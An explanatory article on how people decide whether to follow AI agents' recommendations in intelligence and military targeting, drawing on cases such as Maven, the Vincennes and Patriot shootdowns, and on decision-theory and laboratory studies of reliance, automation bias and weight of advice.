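# How people decide whether to act on an AI agent's recommendation when the stakes are high, and how laboratories study it

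## Who has to decide whether to act on an AI agent's recommendation?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out steps towards a goal and proposes or takes actions. Intelligence analysts, military officers and other professionals increasingly receive recommendations from such systems, and a person usually still decides whether to act on them. Psychologists, human-factors engineers and political scientists study how people make that decision. They mostly use stand-in tasks, such as board games, simulated strikes and forecasting questions, because the real decisions are secret, rare or hard to score. Many older experiments used simpler systems than present-day agents, often trained programs that only recommended a label or a move.

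Suppose an analyst is monitoring a road through drone video and intercepted radio calls. An AI agent has combined the feeds and labeled a convoy of six vehicles "probably hostile". The analyst can pass that judgment to a commander, who may order a strike, or hold it back and look for more evidence. The convoy may be carrying farm workers, whom a strike could kill, or fighters, who could kill soldiers further down the road if the analyst waits. The analyst has a few minutes to decide and cannot see most of what the agent based the label on.

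### What analysts do, and why their judgments are hard to score

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to gather and interpret information. Analysts do the interpreting. According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), they weigh new information against earlier analyses, come up with hypotheses, look for anomalies and tell decision-makers what they have found. An AI agent that interprets evidence adds another delegation, from the analyst to the agent, and the commander may not know which of them a label such as "hostile" came from.

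It is hard to judge how good analysts are at this work. Their sources are incomplete and sometimes deceptive, since an adversary who expects surveillance will hide vehicles or plant false messages. Their decisions typically have no clear answer, according to *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*. Outcomes become known late or never, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from learning them. A commander who strikes the convoy may never learn where it was heading, and one who lets it pass may lose sight of it. A correct warning can look like a false alarm if someone acts on it and prevents the attack. Secrecy also keeps most outsiders from checking any of this.

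Analysts also cannot rely on memory to grade themselves. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research centre, cites experimental evidence that people systematically misremember their own past estimates. The standard for grading is also debatable. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, names accuracy and utility as the prominent standards, and an assessment can be accurate but reach the commander too late to be useful.

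Bad methods can survive for a long time when analysts' judgments aren't scored. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the intelligence profession's methods grew out of the opinions of prestigious insiders, and that agencies endorsed training techniques and judgment aids without systematically testing them. They hypothesise that some current best practice even lowers the quality of analysis. Forecasts are a partial exception to the scoring problem, because a prediction that a government will fall by June can be checked in June, whereas a judgment about the convoy has no set date for an answer. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites earlier research, which found that analysts do relatively well at strategic forecasting.

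### AI in the intelligence agencies

Until recently, intelligence agencies used AI mostly to sort data. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) describes agencies using fairly basic machine learning and computer vision to mine large collections of data and spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. The CIA now plans to use AI to help write assessments. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software over the coming years (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*). These tools would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis said that they would not do the analysts' thinking, and that humans would stay in the process. But key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, so an analyst who receives a drafted one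 has to decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation.

Ellis also said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. These plans and project counts don't show how often the AI's output is right. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has been open about accepting some risk, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

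Intelligence officers have been debating the same plans in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) expect AI to go from tool to collaborator to "strategic partner", with teams of officers and AI systems making decisions within their mission without referring them to superiors. They concede that this would require substantial technical advances. They also want agencies to build trust in AI-generated insights, which is where their emphasis differs most from that of Malphurs (2026) in *We Have Been Here Before*.

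Malphurs, a member of the CIA's Senior Analytic Service, gave an AI model a 1960 article about computers in intelligence work and asked it to compare the article with current debates, then to rewrite it with "AI" in place of "computer". The model was quick and useful for comparison and early drafting but weak at deciding what mattered or what to leave out, and it tended to sound authoritative rather than express uncertainty. Malphurs concludes that such systems are useful under supervision, and that readers easily mistake orderly, confident prose for judgment. One officer's experience of writing one essay cannot show how often analysts make that mistake, and Grunspan and colleagues don't measure it either.

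### AI in military targeting

The US military already uses recommendations of this kind in combat. Its main AI-enabled targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. The main contractor is Palantir, a data-analytics company. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the system in detail. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark them with a yellow box. When a user selects one, the software proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same system. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Large language models, the technology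 behind chatbots, now also let users query the data in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief says that these models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

A Maven user may therefore face successive recommendations about whether an object is a target, what its occupants intend, and how best to hit it. CSIS infers that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

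Officials have said little about how this works in war. In March 2026, eleven days into the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

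Most other claims come from journalists and outside analysts. CSIS states that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long each review took, because many teams can work in parallel and staffs can prepare target lists in advance. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that Maven's exact contribution was unclear. Defense One (2026) objected to press accounts that gave the leading role to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is only one part of the Maven system. CSIS also asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it cites evidence about speed and staffing and gives no error rates. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance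 of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war.

The sharpest dispute is over how effective the human check is. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). After a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, many asked whether AI had helped select the target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* described AI's role in the strike as unclear.

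There are similar arguments about Israel's Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports said operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider those reports probably wrong and point instead to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, commanders made the most important decision before any operator reviewed a target.

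### Terms for following and rejecting advice

Researchers have a fairly settled vocabulary for what can go right and wrong here. The examples below all concern the convoy.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Behaviour: letting an AI recommendation determine or shift one's decision | The analyst leaned towards "unknown", reads the agent's label and reports "hostile". |
| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that the AI will help in an uncertain situation | The analyst expects the agent to be right, yet holds the report because a second source is due in five minutes. |
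| Appropriate reliance | Following recommendations when they are more likely to lead to the better decision, and not otherwise | The analyst accepts the agent's vehicle count, where its record is good, and checks its guess about intent. |
| Overreliance | Following a recommendation when the evidence available to the person favoured not following it | The analyst passes on "hostile" although the video shows children climbing down from the trucks. |
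| Underreliance | Rejecting a recommendation when the evidence available to the person favoured following it | The analyst discards "hostile" although the radio calls discuss an ambush. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | The analyst reads the label and never opens the video. |
| Algorithm aversion | The tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when one knows it to be better than the alternative | The analyst knows that the agent has the better record and overrules it anyway. |
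| Commission error | Acting on wrong machine advice | The agent labels a wedding party hostile and the analyst passes the label on. |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the machine gave no alert | The agent flags nothing, so the analyst never looks at the truck turning towards the base. |

People's trust in an agent can differ from their reliance on it, as the example of the second source shows, so researchers can't tell from a trust questionnaire what people will do. Nor can they infer overreliance from a bad outcome alone, because an analyst who follows an agent with an excellent record, and has no contrary evidence, may have decided well and still been wrong. In many experiments, researchers nevertheless score following wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting correct advice as underreliance, whether or not the decision was reasonable.

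Maven's early history shows how hard the labels are to apply. Lawfare, drawing on Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that the special operators who first received the software found it useless and disconnected it. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Whether the operators were averse to algorithms or sensible depends on how serious the consequences of a false detection were compared with those of missing a gunman. A formal standard for following advice requires the same kind of comparison.

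### Deaths from both kinds of error

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as a warning about rejecting a machine's output. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

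The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the core of that account. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported it as descending and associated it with a military code and an F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. However, the crew had correct readings on their displays but no plain recommendation to hold fire, so the case shows people disregarding sound machine data more clearly than refusing advice.

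The opposite failure occurred in the Iraq war on 23 March 2003, when a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the operators accepted the classification and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board also faulted the criteria Patriot used to classify missiles, and thought the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system had again misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

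A strike in Syria more closely resembles the convoy case. On 26 October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US aircraft hit a van near the village of Barisha, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which relies on Manson's book for Maven's role, reports that Maven detected the van after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards US forces. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Barakat said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

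Even if Barakat is right, "commission error" doesn't fit the case well, because the software correctly detected a vehicle. According to public accounts, people, not the software, judged the vehicle hostile, perhaps because the detection had drawn their attention to it.

### Why researchers turn to the laboratory

Seven years after Barisha, nobody outside the US government can assess that decision. Studying more strikes does not solve the problem. Shabibi examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017, and found that civilian harm was rising and no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so the comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign. It also cannot show what the same officers would have done without the software.

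To study these decisions in an experiment, researchers build a *laboratory analog*, a simplified task that stands in for the real decision, and fix the *ground truth*, the correct answer, before anyone takes part. They choose when the advice will be wrong, which would be irresponsible in a working targeting cell. They can show the same convoy to hundreds of people, give advice to a random half, and count how many change their minds and in which direction. They can also vary the time limit, or describe the adviser as a human to some participants and as a machine to others. Participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the results to real operations.

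## When should a person follow the recommendation?

A person should follow a recommendation when doing so has the lowest expected loss of the available choices, given what they know at the time. The expected loss of a choice is the loss if it goes wrong multiplied by the probability that it does. By this standard, an AI agent's advice is one more piece of evidence, and the person has to decide how much it should change their estimate of the probability that acting is right, and whether the new estimate is high enough to act on.

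### The cost threshold

Suppose, for simplicity, that the analyst watching the convoy also decides whether to strike. The convoy is either hostile or harmless. Striking a harmless convoy is a false action, and holding fire against a hostile one is a missed action. Let C(false action) and C(missed action) be the extra cost of each mistake compared with the right choice in the same situation, and let p be the probability that the convoy is hostile. A strike is a mistake only if the convoy is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false action). The expected cost of holding fire is p × C(missed action). The strike has the lower expected cost when

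p > C(false action) / (C(false action) + C(missed action)).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%.

Pauker and Kassirer derived this rule in the 1970s for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Computer scientists use it too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be right to act as if the less probable state were true. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, the analyst might warn a patrol further down the road about a convoy that is probably harmless. If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for warning is 10%. The agent's label can therefore be reliable enough to justify a warning but not a strike.

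Elkan also notes that it is easy to mistakenly measure the costs from different starting points. For example, someone who counts the soldiers' lives as a benefit of striking and their deaths as a cost of holding fire has counted the same lives twice.

Few people would want to put a number on those lives. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability instead and asking how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify acting. In one of their cases, a patient has a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly, and a doctor can often judge that without exact figures. If a convoy is 80% likely to be hostile, the analyst should hold fire if a false strike is more than four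 times as bad as a miss.

People's thresholds may also shift after a disaster. The crew of the US warship *Stark* failed to treat an Iraqi jet as hostile, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. A year later, another US warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an airliner. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, suggests that the earlier miss made commanders in the Gulf readier to risk a false alarm, and sees the same pattern in the missed warning of 9/11 and the later false alarm over Iraqi weapons. Two pairs of events can't establish this, but McClelland also cites experiments in which people changed their thresholds when the consequences of the errors changed.

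### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose hostile and harmless convoys are equally common, and the analyst labels 70% of each kind correctly while the agent labels 80% correctly. The middle column below multiplies these rates, which assumes that their errors are independent, meaning the agent is no more likely to be wrong about convoys the analyst mislabels than about any others. The right-hand column keeps the same accuracy for both but lets their errors overlap.

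| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 60% |
| Only the agent right | 24% | 20% |
| Only the analyst right | 14% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 10% |
| Chance that the agent is right when they disagree | 63% | 67% |
| Chance that both are right when they agree | 90.3% | 86% |

If their errors are independent, the analyst and the agent disagree about 38% of convoys, and the agent is right in 63% of those cases (0.24/0.38). When they agree, they are right in 90.3% of cases (0.56/0.62). If a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, a strike is justified only when the probability that the convoy is hostile exceeds 90%, so both must judge it hostile. An analyst who holds fire after a disagreement may look averse to algorithms, but can consistently believe that the agent is probably right and that 63% is too low for a strike.

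Some good decisions will turn out badly. About one in ten of the strikes that this rule permits will hit a harmless convoy, and the analyst will often hold fire against a hostile one. For this reason, McClelland warns against judging analysts by a few spectacular outcomes. Many experimenters still score reliance by outcomes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found no settled definition of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed.

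The calculation also depends on how common hostile convoys are. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If only 2% of employees use drugs, just 28% of those who test positive are users, because there are so many more non-users to flag wrongly. Similarly, if only one convoy in ten were hostile, a convoy that both the analyst and the agent called hostile would have a 51% chance of being so, not 90.3%. An agent that does very well on a test set where half the convoys are hostile could therefore justify very few strikes on a road used mostly by farmers.

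### When the analyst and the agent make the same mistakes

Independent errors are unlikely in practice. The analyst and the agent may be watching the same video and reading the same intercepted calls, so a planted message can fool both. In the right-hand column of the table, both are wrong about 10% of convoys instead of 6%. They agree more often, but when they agree, they are right in only 0.60/0.70, or 86%, of cases. That is below the 90% threshold, so the analyst should no longer strike, even though neither the analyst nor the agent has become less accurate. The strike stops being justified once both are wrong about more than 6.25% of convoys, which is only slightly above the original 6%.

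Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found signs of such overlap in ten datasets that included skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. They examined cases in which one person disagreed with an AI and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie. When the AI was wrong, the second person disagreed with it only 47% of the time and otherwise made the same mistake.

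An analyst who overlooks this overlap can do worse with the agent than without it. In this example, a miss has a penalty of 1 and a false strike has a penalty of 9. An analyst working alone at 70% accuracy never reaches the threshold for striking, so the average penalty is 0.50 per convoy because half of the convoys are hostile. Striking whenever the analyst and the agent both judge a convoy hostile lowers the average penalty slightly, to 0.49, if their errors are independent, but raises it to 0.65 if their errors overlap as in the table.

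Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They divide the effect of AI advice into the value of the information it adds and a penalty for using it badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value. One source of the penalty is *correlation neglect*, in which people treat the advice as independent of what they already know and so count shared evidence twice. In their model, a weak AI harms such a person when its information overlaps moderately with the person's own, while a stronger AI can help. When the overlap is large, the best option is always either the person alone or the AI alone. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people combine evidence, but Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions worsened radiologists'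 diagnoses in some circumstances.

### Why average accuracy doesn't settle a single case

The analyst's 70% is also an average, and some convoys are easier to identify than others. Suppose the analyst recognises the trucks from a nearby farm and is 90% sure that they are harmless, but the agent labels them hostile. If errors are independent, the probability that the analyst is right and the agent wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The analyst is therefore right in 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of such disagreements, and should not believe the agent here as they would in an ordinary disagreement. If striking a harmless convoy and sparing a hostile one were equally bad, the analyst should hold fire instead of striking.

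The agent's 80% accuracy also varies by task. It might be very good at counting vehicles and poor at guessing what the people in them intend. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users carried their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next, though a fully rational person would have formed new ones.

It would help if the agent attached a confidence level to each label, but that isn't enough to tell a person when to follow it. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that the person and the AI are both *calibrated*, meaning that events to which either gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for combining the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two alone. The only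 exceptions are rules that essentially always defer to the same party, except perhaps when the other is completely certain. This is because a confidence of 95% is an average over many cases, and may be far too high for the cases in which the other party disagrees.

The theorem concerns what can go wrong in the worst case, not what usually happens. According to Peng and colleagues, combining judgments is safer if the errors are independent or if someone has learned from past cases how the two sets of judgments and the outcomes are related. An analyst would need a record of who was right when they and the agent disagreed, which is hard to get in work where outcomes often stay unknown.

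### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose now that the two mistakes are equally bad, so that the aim is simply to label as many convoys correctly as possible. An analyst who always follows the agent will be right 80% of the time, and one who always ignores it will be right 70% of the time. To beat 80%, the analyst has to reject the agent's advice mainly when it is wrong. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the result, assuming that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them. With the convoy's numbers, accuracy is

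0.56 + 0.24 × (share of correct opposing advice accepted) + 0.14 × (share of wrong opposing advice rejected).

Across their ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. An analyst who behaved like this would label 75% of convoys correctly, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the agent. The high rejection rate is weak evidence of skill at spotting errors, because these people also rejected most of the correct advice they disagreed with.

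Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure how much people lose by following advice too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They exclude cases of agreement because nobody can tell whose judgment the person is following. They compare the person's score with a *baseline*, the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher, and a *benchmark*, the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and picks the better recommendation in each case.

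Suppose the analyst in the convoy example is right 90% of the time on a quarter of convoys, knows which ones they are, and is right just under two-thirds of the time on the rest. The average is still 70%. Out of 1,000 convoys, the analyst and the agent are both right about 560 and disagree about 380. The ideal policy is for the analyst to keep their own label in the 65 disagreements where they are sure and accept the agent's in the other 315. This yields 825 correct labels, which is the benchmark. Always following the agent yields 800, which is the baseline.

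An analyst who follows the agent in half of the disagreements, chosen without regard to how sure they are, would get 750 labels right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the agent in half would choose the most favourable half and get about 775. Compared with the benchmark, the analyst loses 50 correct labels by following the agent too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and another 25 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide both by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 25, giving losses of 2 and 1.

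The two losses call for different kinds of help. Telling this analyst that the agent is right 80% of the time might reduce the reliance loss, but to reduce the discrimination loss, the analyst needs to learn which of the agent's labels to doubt. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this did little harm, and nearly all of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

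That result depends on how one estimates the ideal. No two questions were alike, so the researchers couldn't observe how often the AI was right on exactly the same kind of question. Their main analysis assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded answers, which makes the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions. The framework also assumes a choice between two recommendations, but a real analyst might follow neither and ask for another drone pass.

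*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment, in which people received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials, through interfaces of varying richness. With one interface, people followed 68% of the correct advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% of the correct advice and overrode 35% of the wrong advice. They followed the advice more often with the second interface but were no better at telling when it was wrong. They still made more correct decisions overall because most of the advice was correct.

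### Is moving towards the advice a bias?

Researchers often describe a person who shifts towards an AI's answer as showing *anchoring bias*. The term comes from experiments like that of Tversky and Kahneman (1974), who spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. Shifting towards the number was an error because the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

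An AI's advice is usually relevant to the question. An analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance that a convoy is hostile, then learns that an agent with 80% accuracy has labeled it hostile, should raise that estimate to 63%. If an experimenter had chosen this convoy because the agent was wrong about it, the advice would make the analyst's estimate worse, and the experimenter might record a bias even though the analyst had used the evidence correctly.

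Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this argument against a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. Participants predicted whether students would pass a class, with advice from an AI that the researchers said was 85% accurate but that was right only around 60% of the time in the main trials. Where the AI was wrong, people who had its advice did worse than those who didn't, and the researchers took this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins objects that participants had every reason to believe the stated figure, which matched what they had seen in training, and that the same willingness to follow the AI improved their answers where it was right. Collins thinks people more often move too little towards good advice than too much. The low acceptance rate that Berger and colleagues found supports this.

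*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists gave an AI's estimates about half the weight in their final answers, and it still uses the disputed label "anchoring" for this, calling the effect moderate. Whether half is too much depends on how accurate the AI was compared with the pathologists. The AI's influence grew somewhat under time pressure. The paper presents this as stronger anchoring, but it could also be sensible, since someone who has had less time to look has weaker evidence of their own.

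This defence shows that some movement towards the advice is rational, but not that people move by the right amount. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Even among very experienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. Those readers could judge most of these images well, so they deferred a lot to an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. How much of the fall was unreasonable depends on how accurate they believed the AI to be and how clear each image was.

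How much people change their estimates also fits poorly with the simplest rational model. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI gave its view. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Under that model, people who are nearly certain should move less than people who are unsure. An analyst who puts the chance of hostility at 5% should go up to only 17% on the agent's word, while one who starts at 30% should go up to 63%. Participants did the opposite and moved most when the AI contradicted a confident view, even when they had been told how accurate the AI was. Kovach and colleagues add that when people don't know how an AI produces its advice, there is no single correct amount by which to move, so calling the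 shift rational or biased requires an assumption about what they believed.

The defence also assumes that the person has their own evidence to combine with the advice. An analyst who reads the label "hostile" and then watches the video only for signs of weapons will probably agree with the agent. That agreement isn't a second opinion, so the 90.3% figure no longer applies to it. This is automation bias, and it can do harm even when the agent deserves a lot of weight.

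### Judgments with no correct answer to check

All of these calculations depend on how often the agent is right, which people can only measure by comparing its past advice with the truth. Investigators might eventually establish who was in the convoy, but they may never learn whether a foreign leader was bluffing or which of several policies would have worked best. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that for personal and moral advice there may be no single correct answer. The study examined how people choose between AI advisers whose decisions and reasons match their own to different degrees, which researchers can do without knowing the right choice.

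The threshold includes a judgment of this kind. No record of past strikes can establish that killing a truckload of farm workers is nine times as bad as letting a truckload of fighters through, but an agent that recommends a strike has relied on some such ratio, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. An analyst can still apply part of the standard by checking the claims that have answers, such as the number of vehicles, and by asking what probability and costs would make the recommendation sensible. But without a ground truth, nobody can calculate how often a person should follow the agent's advice.

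## How does a laboratory stand in for such a decision?

Researchers build a stand-in from a task whose answer they know, a source of advice, and a way to record how the advice changes people's decisions. Most experiments follow the *judge-advisor system*, which the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final one. Only the judge decides, just as an analyst decides what to do after an AI agent labels a convoy.

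The questions usually ask for a number, such as the calories in a food or the distance between two cities. As *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) explains, numbers let researchers measure how far a judge moves towards the advice. They call this share the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

A judge who guesses 400 kilometres, hears 600 and settles on 480 has moved 40% of the way towards the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. A judge should move halfway if the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, so judges gave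 even the better-sounding advisers slightly less than equal weight.

An average weight of 0.4 may mean that everyone moved 40% of the way to the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* that people first decide whether to use advice and only then how much to move. Their participants noticeably changed their answers in only 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task. The formula can also give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who guesses 599, hears 600 and settles on 604 has a weight of 5. Researchers usually cap the weight at 1, though Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5 to include people who became more confident than the adviser.

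### The simulated cockpit

Research on automation supplied another model for these experiments. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to monitor a simulated flight with people who monitored it themselves. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It did not announce six, where students could make an omission error, and gave a wrong instruction on another six, where they could make a commission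 error. The experimenters told students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

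Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. Aviation Today wrote in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that such results should cause alarm about cockpit design. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed those with it. The NASA figures show this only for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, but they got barely more right than the 88 they would have got by obeying it every time.

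An advantage of this design over many later ones is that participants had the correct reading on the screen and knew it was reliable, so following a wrong instruction was overreliance in the strict sense, not bad luck with a good adviser. But checking a gauge took the students' attention away from the joystick task they had to keep doing, and missing a gauge endangered nobody. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave professional pilots similar opportunities for error, and Skitka reports that the problem persisted among them.

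The experiment could not show whether students who obeyed a wrong instruction had failed to look at the gauge or had looked and believed the computer. Skitka therefore wrote scenarios that described both the gauge and the computer and stated each one's reliability as 99%, 80% or 50%. Nobody could overlook the gauge in these scenarios, so any remaining preference for the computer had to come from how people weighed the two. But a written scenario involves no monitoring, the activity that the computer had disrupted in the experiment.

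### Where the advice comes from

The aid in the cockpit followed a script, so the experimenters could choose when it made mistakes. A working AI model makes more realistic mistakes, but a good one may make too few to study. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, trained a model to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. It was right 86% of the time, which would have meant about two mistakes in the 16 reviews each participant saw, so the researchers selected reviews to make it right on exactly half.

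This gave the researchers plenty of wrong advice to study, but it also made the adviser no more accurate than a coin toss. They told participants roughly how the AI worked but not how accurate it was. As in the student-prediction experiment that Collins criticised, people could score badly because they reasonably expected the AI to be fairly good.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used people's answers as the "AI" advice. They averaged about 50 people's answers to each question and, separately for each participant, randomly moved some of the averages towards or away from the truth. They told half of the participants that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from people. Both groups' advice was produced in the same way, so any systematic difference had to come from the label. In three of the four tasks, participants who were told the advice came from an AI changed their answers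 more often. The exception was spotting sarcasm, which most participants expected people to be better at. The drawback of using disguised human advice is that it probably contains human mistakes, which are likely to overlap with the participants' own and may be harder for them to spot than a real model's errors.

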